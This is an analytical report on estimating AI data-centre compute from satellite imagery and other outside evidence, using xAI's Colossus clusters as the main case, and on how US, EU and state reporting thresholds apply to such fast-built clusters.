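Epoch AI's estimates were almost exactly right in the two cases where it obtained a site's true cooling capacity. In other cases it could compare the model's estimates with a different figure, such as one based on a known number of chips, and the estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. But the errors were larger at first, and Epoch AI adjusted the model partly to fit these reference figures, so the range probably slightly overstates how accurate the model would be on a new site. The broader margin, a factor of 1.4 in four cases out of five, is a safer guide.

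Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated the power at 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres, which can hold tens of thousands of chips, have no obvious fans outside, and the cooling model doesn't cover them. Using several sources is the best protection against such errors. For each building at Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

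The database's coverage has grown quickly. When it opened in November 2025, it contained 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 15% of the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By September 2026, the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the total. On 3 December 2026, the estimate was 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The interval is wide largely because Epoch AI has to estimate the world's total compute from chip sales.

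The 46% figure is not the chance of finding a given cluster, because Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, leaves out most of those that opened before 2024, and still concentrates on the United States. Much of the missing compute is probably in data centres below 100 MW that nobody is trying to hide. An American site the size of Colossus 2 is unlikely to be missing from the list. The share of the largest clusters that Epoch AI finds before they start operating would be more useful to an overseer, but calculating it would require a complete list from another source, and none exists.

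### What a conversion hides

Colossus showed far fewer outward signs of construction than a new campus would. At New Carlisle, Amazon cleared the land about 16 months before the first chips were working, and free satellite images show that sort of change well. In Memphis, xAI used an existing factory whose roof dated from about 2010. The factory already had a cooling tower, heavy power connections and full air conditioning, so some of the equipment that helps to identify a data centre predated xAI.

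Epoch AI's rule of adding 150 days to the completion of the roof doesn't work here either, since the whole Colossus project took only 131 days. If an analyst in April 2024 had somehow known what the road was for, treated it as equivalent to a finished roof, and added 150 days, the forecast would have been 21 September. That is nearly three weeks after the whole cluster was online and six weeks after Epoch AI's date for the first 25,000 chips. The rule has an exception for sites where cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, but it only makes the date later, and for a builder as fast as xAI the default date is already too late.

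A conversion still needs new generators, cooling units and usually a substation, but these tend to arrive late. The generators at Colossus started to appear in June, and Musk said training began on 22 July. This equipment is also hard to see in free images, where a generator the size of a semi-trailer would cover a pixel or two. An analyst would need to buy a sharp image of the right factory in the right month.

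Epoch AI's dates for Colossus don't show that outsiders could have spotted the construction as it happened. Its database opened about a year and a half after work began in Memphis, so it dated the road to April 2024 by going back through old images of a site that was already famous. Colossus 2 is a slightly better test because people were watching it during construction, but Epoch AI still relied partly on the company. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's note on the site, which bases its view that 110,000 processors were operational on both the turbines visible in images and Musk's earlier posts.

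The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* studies two sites, Colossus and a data centre in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. It similarly finds that satellite images work well for following construction but poorly for finding data centres from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic. Its author contributed to Epoch AI's database, so this isn't an independent check on Epoch AI's work, but that background gave the author no obvious reason to play down the method.

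An image of the Ajman site from May 2024 shows storage units and two fenced yards, five months before the developer, Khazna, announced the project. An observer could not have known from the image that a data centre was coming. Once the location was public, observers could use images to check Khazna's claims. Khazna said in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows that the builders hadn't finished laying the foundations, and the metal supports were only nearing completion in August.

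For Colossus, the study used an image from October 2025, more than a year after the cluster opened, to test whether an analyst could recognise the equipment. The author also estimated the capacity of one substation. In July 2024 the utility had marked two substations on a satellite picture and labelled one of them 150 MW. A third, built later, was about the same size, so the author inferred that it was also 150 MW, which matches what the utility has said about its expansion. This estimate depended on the utility's label, and the picture the utility used was from April 2023, a year before xAI started work.

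Images taken during construction can sometimes show where rows of racks will go, because the layout is visible on the foundations before the roof goes on. This doesn't work for a converted factory, which already has a roof. Thermal images might partly make up for this. The Federation of American Scientists mentions HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 whose thermal images have 3.5-metre pixels. Waste heat could show that a quiet-looking factory had filled up with working chips, but only after the chips were switched on, so it would be better for confirming a start date than for giving advance notice of one.

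### How small a cluster can satellites find?

Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit for reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. The evidence comes from an image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew 0.5 to 3.2 MW.

Cooling gives a physical reason to expect a limit around there. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 MW of heat and needs cooling towers or large chillers, although the computers could fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a small building looks odd. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and a cluster of 100 fits into a shipping container.

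Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the limit rests on a single piece of open research, which shows that detection at 10 MW is possible but doesn't establish the smallest site that anyone could find. More effort might reveal smaller ones, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. The limit also assumes that nobody is hiding the site. And a classifier that catches every large data centre may still flag many factories by mistake, which matters a lot in a search of a whole country.

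Clusters like Colossus are easily large enough to exceed the limit. Colossus's first 100,000 chips were ten times the limit, and Colossus 2 is now almost 150 times. But the argument that these buildings look unusual is weaker when a developer converts a large factory. Among commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres, 43% have a cooling tower, and the Electrolux factory that houses Colossus, which covers about 73,000 square metres, already had one. An observer would need to notice how much cooling equipment there was or how quickly it was being added.

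Electricity records could narrow the search, since AI data centres tend to draw a high and steady load, but they could also produce false leads. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some with capacities of up to 500 MW, and some industrial plants also run continuously. While a project like the one in Memphis is still under way, it would probably be quicker to ask the utility who has requested the power.

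### Who is using it, and for what?

Outsiders can find a cluster and estimate its size without knowing who is using it. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent compute from other companies, and the arrangement for a particular site is often secret. The user is uncertain even at the Omaha site, where Epoch AI's cooling estimate came so close. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the site at 199,000 H100-equivalents and lists Google as the owner of the chips, but marks the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative".

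It is harder still to tell what the chips are doing. Satellite images don't show the inside of a building, and the outside of a finished data centre changes little from week to week apart from the vehicles in its car park. A cluster running a large training job may look the same from above as one answering chatbot users.

Outsiders had no way to verify Musk's claim of 22 July 2024 that training had started. They could check the electricity supply, and Patel did. Data Center Dynamics thought it unlikely that training had begun, because a new cluster normally needs some time for debugging first, but it was judging from how such projects usually go.

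## How long does a large training run take on such a cluster, and who would know of it?

Outsiders couldn't check whether training had begun in Memphis in July 2024, but anyone who knows a cluster's size can estimate how long a given run would take on it. The most useful totals to calculate are 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, the main legal thresholds for training runs. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have taken about a month on the first 100,000 chips at Colossus, and would take about two days on Colossus 2 at its present size.

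### Run times

The calculation needs the size of the run, the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the utilisation:

run time in seconds = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)

In 16-bit arithmetic, 100,000 H100s have a theoretical speed of 100,000 × 989 trillion, or 9.89 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, they perform about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 253,000 seconds, or 2.9 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 29 days, and one of 10²⁷ takes almost ten months.

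In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents by July. A cluster of that size performs about 4.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 40% utilisation, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take less than three days and one of 10²⁷ FLOP about 27 days. The table shows the times under other conditions. Its last row uses Epoch AI's latest figure for Colossus 2.

| Cluster | Arithmetic | Utilisation | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
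|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 16-bit | 40% | 2.9 days | 29 days | 293 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 8-bit | 40% | 1.5 days | 15 days | 146 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 16-bit | 11% | 11 days | 106 days | 2.9 years |
| 25,000 H100s | 16-bit | 40% | 12 days | 117 days | 3.2 years |
| 1.1 million H100-equivalents | 16-bit | 40% | 6 hours | 2.7 days | 27 days |
| 1.1 million H100-equivalents | 16-bit | 11% | 23 hours | 9.7 days | 97 days |
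| 1.475 million H100-equivalents | 16-bit | 40% | 5 hours | 2 days | 20 days |

Using 8-bit numbers halves the time in theory. Developers usually keep some steps in a more precise format, so the real saving is smaller.

The 11% in the table comes from xAI. The Information, citing a person who had seen an internal memo, reported that xAI was getting about 11% of the theoretical speed from around 500,000 Nvidia chips. If that is an average over all the chips' work, a single well-tuned run could have achieved a much higher percentage. But the figure shows that a developer can own a huge number of chips and still train slowly.

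A run may also use only part of a cluster. Semafor reported in September 2024 that industry experts doubted whether xAI had the power or the technical ability to run 100,000 H100s at once. Adding together the chips at neighbouring sites can also overstate how many a single run can use. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX struggled with delays in the connection between Colossus 1 and two other campuses more than ten miles away. An ageing network and a mixture of chip generations made the problem worse.

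None of these obstacles offsets the growth in cluster size. Colossus 2's utilisation would have to fall below 3% before a run of 10²⁶ FLOP took as long on the whole cluster as on the first 100,000 chips at 40% utilisation. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) makes a similar point by counting how many times the largest site could repeat an older model's training run in a month. By the same method, Colossus 2 could now complete about fifteen runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days.

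### What xAI disclosed about Grok

xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025. It was the first model in Epoch AI's data with an estimated training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP, but the run could have passed that total months earlier. Suppose that training began on 22 July 2024, as Musk said, on the 32,000 chips that Patel thought the site could power. At 40% utilisation the run would have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of July and reached about 4.6 × 10²⁵ by 2 September. If xAI had then spread the same run over all 100,000 chips, it would have passed 10²⁶ around 18 September. A new run started on 2 September would have got there around 1 October.

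xAI could have passed the mark by these dates, but nobody outside the company knows whether it used the chips in either way. Both dates are more than four months before the launch. The size of the cluster also suggests an upper limit on Grok 3's training compute. From 2 September to mid-February, the first 100,000 chips could have done about 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation. Grok 3 probably used less, since xAI must have needed some of the time for tests and other work.

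At its launches, xAI gave ratios of training compute instead of totals. It said Grok 3 used ten times as much as Grok 2, but readers can calculate a total from this only if they know the figure for Grok 2. In July 2025, it presented Grok 4 as using about as much compute as Grok 3 for pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of data, and much more for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

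Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost $490 million. It based this on what it knew about Grok 3 and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up. That many H100-hours would take 51 days on 200,000 chips. Epoch AI separately puts the total computation at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Together, the two estimates imply that the chips ran at 57% of their peak 16-bit speed, above the range Epoch AI considers typical. If xAI did most of the work in 8-bit, they imply a more ordinary 29% of peak 8-bit speed. Otherwise, one of the estimates is probably somewhat off.

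In a summary that was still current in July 2026, a year after Grok 4's launch, Epoch AI called it the largest known training run. Colossus 2 could now do as much computation in ten days. Larger runs had probably taken place by then without becoming publicly known.

SpaceX did mention a newer run before its stock-market listing. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 3 June, the company told investors that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 and expected its next models to grow towards several trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Outsiders therefore knew where the run was and had a rough idea of the company's ambitions. But they couldn't calculate training compute from the number of parameters alone, because it also depends on how much data the model processes.

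Estimates for other developers can be even rougher. Epoch AI inferred from remarks about the cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet that training took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. This ninefold range is much wider than Epoch AI's usual margin for the power of a large site. Outsiders therefore tend to know much more about the clusters than about the training runs.

### The same chips can do different work

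A cluster's size shows what a developer could train, but the developer may be using it for inference or experiments instead. The owner can move chips between these jobs at will. Even Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute each of the five largest developers uses don't separate training from research and inference.

SpaceXAI's clusters and their tenants provide examples of several kinds of work:

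- SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 in June 2026.
- The coding company Cursor used Colossus 2 for part of the training of its Composer model, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*.
- Anthropic uses Colossus 1 for inference, according to a report in Tom's Hardware.
- Google described the chips it rents from SpaceX as temporary extra capacity to meet demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for businesses, The Next Web reported. This also suggests inference.

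Inference makes sense at Colossus 1 because a finished model needs only a small group of chips to answer a question, so a mixture of chip types matters less. But Anthropic could switch to training. When SpaceX described the agreement to investors, it mentioned no limit on what Anthropic may do with the chips. At 40% utilisation, all of Colossus 1 could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in under eleven days, though a training run across its mixed chips would probably take longer.

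To rule out a large run at a known site, an inspector would need evidence from inside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done. An inspector checks the register, for example by repeating some of the declared work on a computer that both sides trust. The data centre then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

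Ruling out a large training run gets harder as clusters grow. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have used about 8% of the computation that the first 100,000 chips at Colossus could perform in a year at 40% utilisation. For Colossus 2, the figure is about 0.5%. An inspector who could account for 99% of a year's chip-hours could therefore have ruled out such a run at the first cluster but not at the second.

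Another of Scher and Thiergart's proposals avoids the accounting. An operator could connect chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry the text of questions and answers, but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange during training. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access for inspectors. It would suit a site that does only inference, though the owner could no longer freely switch it back to training.

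### Who could report a run

The developer knows the most about a training run. It chooses the model's size and the amount of data, so it can estimate the total compute before the run starts. It also knows which number format it uses and what utilisation it achieves, which are the two things outsiders find hardest to guess. A regulator that wants a figure in advance has to get it from the developer or from someone the developer has told.

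A cloud provider knows who its customer is, how many chips the customer has and for how long, so it can calculate the most compute the customer could have used. Google, for example, rents about 110,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX. Even if all were H100s, the slowest type that Epoch AI counts at the Colossus sites, they could perform about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP a month at 40% utilisation. SpaceX could report that figure without looking at Google's data, but it couldn't tell from the contract alone whether Google had done one large training run, a hundred small ones or none.

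The provider might learn more from its own equipment, since the chips in a large run exchange data constantly, while those running separate inference jobs hardly need to. Baker and colleagues propose checking this independently, either with sensors that record things such as power use or with devices that intercept the data passing between chips. The devices and the methods for analysing their data still need development, so for now a provider's report mostly shows who rented which computing resources.

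The owner of a building may know much less than the owner of the chips inside it. The landlord of the Memphis factory xAI rented could have confirmed the tenant and the lease, but had no reason to know what the servers were computing.

A power company knows how much electricity a site takes from the grid and when, which can confirm that the chips are busy. The pattern might also suggest training, because thousands of chips working on one model tend to calculate and wait at the same time, making the load rise and fall. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to tell one kind of work from another by power use if a well-resourced state were trying to hide it. Temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could then learn how each kind of work affects power use. If a company had no reason to disguise its load, its work would presumably be easier to identify.

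The Memphis utility sees only part of Colossus 2's power use, because much of the power comes from gas turbines on or near the site. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that SpaceX is also installing batteries there that can store 5.9 gigawatt-hours. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of the facility's power, the batteries could run the whole facility for nearly five hours. Batteries like these can smooth out swings in demand, so a meter on the grid connection would record a steadier load than one next to the servers.

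Employees can report things that meters can't measure, such as the purpose of a run or a false statement to a regulator. The leaked utilisation figure is a small example, since outsiders had no other way to learn it. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. During a month-long run, an uneasy employee has time to consult a lawyer and come forward before it ends. With a two-day run, the employee would have to speak up while colleagues were still preparing it.

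### When the owner becomes a landlord

xAI owned the chips on which it trained its first models at Colossus, so no cloud provider had a contract or invoice that a regulator could request. A rule requiring cloud companies to report their largest customers would have missed the largest known cluster in the world, unless it also covered companies that use their own compute. The utility and the chip supplier knew something about the cluster, but not what xAI was training on it.

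SpaceX is now also a large cloud provider. In its June filing, it said that Anthropic was renting about 325,000 Nvidia chips across Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month, under an agreement that runs to May 2029. Anthropic keeps the rights to its models and data. Epoch AI also lists Anthropic as a tenant at both sites. SpaceX also said it had agreed to supply Cursor, which Epoch AI lists as a user of only Colossus 2, along with SpaceXAI and Anthropic.

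Epoch AI's June list no longer covers everyone who rents from SpaceX. Google's contract sets a full price of $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, according to Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026). In October, Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026) named Anthropic and Google as lessees. Reflection AI, a smaller developer, agreed to pay $150 million a month through 2029, as Constantin reported in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (2026). SpaceX also talked to Microsoft over the summer, according to The Information's *How SpaceX's AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*. The published terms of the Google and Reflection contracts don't show which of SpaceX's buildings they cover.

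The public knows this much largely because SpaceX was about to sell shares. The May version of its filing gave the monthly price in a passage on Anthropic, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted. The June version added the number of chips. In 2024 xAI was a private company and had no such filing to make, and a private cloud provider could keep the same facts to itself today. Even an up-to-date list of tenants could soon be wrong, because after an initial period either side can end the Anthropic agreement with 90 days' notice. SpaceX told investors that this lets it take the capacity back for its own projects.

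Renting makes it harder for outsiders to estimate how much compute a developer has. When a developer owns its clusters and is their only user, analysts can estimate its compute from its buildings. Epoch AI wrote that it knew a lot about xAI's compute because of the Colossus sites but was less certain about Anthropic's. When several companies share a site, satellite images show only the total, and an analyst needs the contracts to divide it up. Renting therefore helps a regulator who can demand those contracts, though it may hurt a researcher who relies on public information.

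A compute supplier can also buy its tenant. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in August that SpaceX had agreed to buy Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, for $60 billion and expected to complete the purchase in the third quarter. Anysphere could then keep training Composer on the same chips at Colossus 2, but its compute supplier would also be its owner.

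## Do reporting thresholds catch clusters and companies that appear this fast?

Developers and cloud providers have to report a cluster or training run to a regulator only if a rule covers it, and most of these rules apply only above a threshold. Under the US executive order of October 2023, the combined speed of the first 100,000 chips at Colossus was either 1% below the reporting threshold for clusters or about twice that threshold, depending on a detail the order didn't specify. The order is no longer in force, and the main laws that followed it have no cluster threshold. In California, most duties also depend on a company's revenue in the previous year, so a new company could build a frontier-scale cluster and train a model on it before those duties apply.

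### The order of October 2023

President Biden's order told the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of report. Companies that were developing powerful general-purpose models, or had shown that they intended to, had to describe what they were training or planned to train, how they protected it, and how it performed in safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report its location and computing power.

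The department was supposed to define and update the technical conditions, but the order set defaults to apply until it did. The default threshold for models was 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. For clusters, it was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second.

The order didn't specify a number format or mention sparsity, so the same chips could have quite different speeds on paper. It counted "integer or floating-point operations", and an H100 performs twice as many of these per second in 8-bit as in 16-bit. Sparsity is a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero, and the larger of Nvidia's advertised speeds rely on it.

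| How operations are counted | Speed of 100,000 H100s | H100s needed to reach 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, without sparsity | 9.9 × 10¹⁹ | 101,000 |
| 8-bit, without sparsity | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 50,500 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 4.0 × 10²⁰ | 25,300 |

The words "theoretical maximum" suggest 8-bit, since developers can do much of a training run in that format. But 16-bit was the more common basis for describing training speed in 2024, and xAI could have argued on 2 September that its cluster was about 1,100 chips short of the threshold in 16-bit. No other known site would have reached it either, because Colossus was the largest. In 8-bit, the Google site that Colossus had just overtaken, with 80,000 H100-equivalents, would have reached the threshold first and was already well above it, if its chips formed a single cluster.

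The choice of number format also changes when Colossus crossed the threshold. In 8-bit without sparsity, it crossed between 11 August and 2 September 2024. In 16-bit, it crossed only when xAI added more chips, some time before 17 February 2025. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so by the 16-bit measure the order may never have covered the largest cluster in the world.

### The Commerce Department's version

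Nine days after Musk announced that Colossus was online, the Commerce Department published a proposed reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). It kept both numbers but changed the definition of a cluster in four ways:

- Speed had to be calculated without sparsity.
- A multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in training, counted as two operations.
- The network joining the machines had to be faster than 300 gigabits per second, where the order had required only 100.
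- The machines no longer had to be in a single data centre.

The first two changes removed some ambiguity. Chip makers already count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, but a company that counted them as one could have halved its cluster's reported speed. The department still didn't name a number format, so the choice of format could change the reported speed by a factor of two, which was enough to decide Colossus's status.

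Dropping the single-site condition makes the proposed rule better at covering companies that expand as xAI has. The order counted two campuses a few miles apart as two clusters, however fast the connection between them. The proposed rule would have counted them as one if the links were fast enough. But the rule also set a higher network speed, so a company could have stayed below the threshold by joining two halves of a cluster with slower links, although this would have made it harder to train one model across both.

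xAI was building so fast that its cluster would soon have left the range in which the definition is ambiguous. The proposed rule also covered clusters that a company planned to acquire or develop in the following six months. xAI started work on its second 100,000 chips around the middle of November 2024, and a cluster of 200,000 H100s is above 10²⁰ FLOP/s in any format.

The proposal would also have handled newcomers better than the department's earlier approach. The department's first reports came from a mandatory survey, which it sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop the relevant models. A company it had overlooked would not have received the survey. The proposed rule would have required companies to come forward without being asked. It had no revenue test, so it would have covered xAI however little it sold.

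Even after carrying out a survey, the department could only estimate that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. This suggests that it didn't know whether its rule would apply to anybody, and the missing number format probably added to the uncertainty. The rule was still a proposal when the order was revoked.

The order also required developers to report plans to train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 was above that limit. If xAI was already planning a run of that size in the summer of 2024, it had to report the plan even if its cluster was 1% too slow to meet the cluster threshold. But only xAI knew what it was planning. The cluster threshold was the only part of the order that an outsider could have enforced without the developer's help, because anyone who could count the chips could check the cluster.

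### How quickly a cluster threshold ages

At a rate of one doubling every seven months, the largest site's computing power grows tenfold in just over 23 months. A threshold that matches the largest cluster when it is set will therefore be about a tenth of the largest cluster's computing power two years later. The order's threshold has fallen behind at roughly this rate. Colossus 2, with 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, has a theoretical speed of about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in 16-bit, almost 15 times the threshold that the first 100,000 chips fell just short of 27 months earlier.

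The number of sites above the reporting threshold has also grown. Measured by 16-bit performance, Epoch AI's data included none in September 2024 and about two dozen by early June 2026, most of them in the United States and some in China and Malaysia. Not all of these would legally count as single clusters. Still, a regulator who had planned for a few reports from the largest developers would now be receiving them from cloud companies across the United States.

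As clusters grow, a fixed threshold still catches the largest ones, but it also catches more and more of the others, which adds paperwork and makes each report less informative. In 2024, a report would have meant that a company had one of the largest clusters in the world, but today it would mean only that the company had a cluster at least 7% as large as the leader's. To keep the original meaning, the department would have to more than triple the threshold each year. It took more than ten months just to get from the order to a proposed rule, and at the growth rate since then, the largest site nearly triples in that time.

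A rule could avoid repeated revisions by setting its threshold at a fraction of the largest known cluster's computing power, such as a tenth, which is now about 150,000 H100-equivalents. But companies would find it hard to plan around a threshold that moved whenever a competitor finished a building, and outside estimates of the largest site can be off by a factor of 1.4. A threshold that rose by a fixed percentage every year would be easier to follow, but it would assume a growth rate that might not last.

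Whether to raise the reporting threshold depends on its purpose. If a regulator wants to know who is in the lead, the threshold has to rise as the largest clusters get faster. But 10²⁰ FLOP/s is as relevant as it was in 2023 to a regulator worried about models above a certain absolute size, because a cluster of that speed can still complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month.

### The laws that came after

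The table compares the order with three laws passed since 2024 and the main federal bill.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Run threshold | Company test |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Revoked in January 2025 | 10²⁶ operations | None |
| EU AI Act | In force, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | 10²⁵ FLOP | None |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million for most duties |
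| New York, RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, applies from January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill introduced in July 2026 | 10²⁶ operations | Duties rise with the developer's size |

Illinois has also passed a law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, says the California, New York and Illinois laws all focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, credits California with inspiring the other two.

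The European, Californian and New York laws have no cluster threshold, and their requirements apply only once there is a model. The order's cluster threshold was probably the only one that Colossus could have crossed just by existing. SpaceXAI can now run a cluster almost 15 times over that threshold without having to report the cluster itself to any of these three jurisdictions' authorities.

The European threshold works differently from the American ones and has no revenue test. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk, so its developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can try to show that the model doesn't pose such a risk. The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, based on evidence such as test results or the number of users, and it can change the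 threshold without a new law. On the assumptions used earlier for Grok 3, xAI's training run would have passed the European threshold by the end of July 2024, when the company was barely a year old, though these duties didn't begin until August 2025.

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers who have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Inside Global Tech's *California governor signs landmark AI safety legislation* (2025). It can therefore cover a developer sooner than a rule that applies only once a model is finished. The operation count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). This matters because xAI presented the extra compute in Grok 4 as mostly reinforcement learning.

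Whether a model exceeds a threshold can still depend on what counts towards the total. A developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, which then gains much of the larger model's ability. Under the EU AI Act's explanatory text, the total includes the compute used to generate such data. California's definition refers to the training of the model and later changes to it, so a developer could more easily leave the data generation out. The same small model might therefore be above one threshold and below the other even if the two numbers were equal.

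The FRONTIER Act would create a federal version of this system. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), written for a company that sells legislation-tracking software, describes a bipartisan bill that six House members introduced on 23 July 2026 and that went to two committees. The bill uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations but lets officials adjust its thresholds by rule. Large developers would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report safety incidents, and the very largest would also have to hire licensed independent verifiers. In late November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still calling for federal legislation.

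The power to adjust thresholds by rule is useful when compute grows this fast, but California's legislators removed a similar power from SB 53. *SB53 APCP analysis September 2025* (2025), a committee analysis of the bill, lists the changes made to win over opponents, including the removal of the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a developer by regulation. Instead, from January 2027 the state's technology department must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions. Any update would require a new law, and the largest site more than triples in size each year.

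### A huge cluster and no revenue

California's revenue test is meant to spare small companies. It defines a "large frontier developer" as one that, "together with its affiliates", had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year (quoted in Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements*, 2025). An earlier version of the bill set the figure at $100 million. Most of the law's duties apply only to a company that exceeds both the revenue threshold and the run threshold.

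A developer that passes only the run threshold must publish basic information about a new model when it releases it, and must report critical safety incidents. It doesn't have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks or send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks of using its models internally. Those two requirements are the most likely to give the state information before a model is released.

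Revenue is a poor measure of a new AI developer's size because the company must raise money, build or rent a cluster, and train a model before it has anything to sell. The faster it can build, the more its compute can grow before its sales do. The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that first earns $500 million in 2027 would become a large developer on 1 January 2028. If it had started building in January 2027 at xAI's pace, it could have had 100,000 chips by May, completed a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in June and released the model in the autumn, before it counted as a large developer.

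xAI in 2024 fits this pattern closely, if one supposes that SB 53 was already in force. By starting a run that it intended to take past 10²⁶ operations, the company would have become a frontier developer. To decide whether it was a large one, the state would have looked at its revenue in 2023, the year in which xAI launched. It can't plausibly have earned $500 million in a few months with a product that was barely available. When Grok 3 came out in February 2025, the relevant year would have been 2024, and xAI would have needed to go from almost nothing to half a billion dollars in its first full year. On its own revenue, then, the owner of the largest known cluster in the world would very probably have counted as small.

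The reference to affiliates could have changed the result. SB 53 defines an affiliate as a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it. Musk also controlled SpaceX and the social network X, each of which earned far more than $500 million a year. If the state had treated the three companies as under common control, which seems the natural reading, xAI would have been a large developer from the start. But it would have qualified because of Musk's other businesses, not anything it had built in Memphis.

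SpaceXAI now exceeds California's $500 million revenue threshold because it is part of a company that receives $1.25 billion a month from Anthropic alone. The threshold is less likely to catch a new developer that has rich investors but no affiliate with high revenue. Reflection AI, for example, has agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for compute. At the prices per chip that Anthropic and Google pay, this would rent between 18,000 and 39,000 chips. Even if they were all H100s, they could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in two and a half to five and a half months at 40% utilisation. Reflection would be spending $1.8 billion a year on compute, but California would still treat it as a small developer if its revenue were below $500 million.

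New York's legislature first passed a test that would have handled such companies better. It covered developers who had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had spent more than $100 million on compute to train such models. Spending rises at about the same time as compute, so low sales would not have kept xAI and Reflection below the threshold for long. However, the test applied only after a developer had trained its first such model. The legislature and the governor then agreed to replace it with California's revenue threshold, which simplifies compliance for companies that operate in both states but brings back the gap for newcomers.

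### The dispute over 10²⁵

Most of the current argument about thresholds has little to do with construction speed. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. This is a serious problem for a threshold meant to identify the most capable models, because Anthropic is one of the two or three leading developers. Anthropic proposes lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers.

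McCandlish's statement is probably right, although outsiders can't check his figures and his employer, Anthropic, wants a lower threshold. Anthropic knows the real figures, and it gains nothing obvious by admitting that many of its models are too small to trigger California's model-by-model duties.

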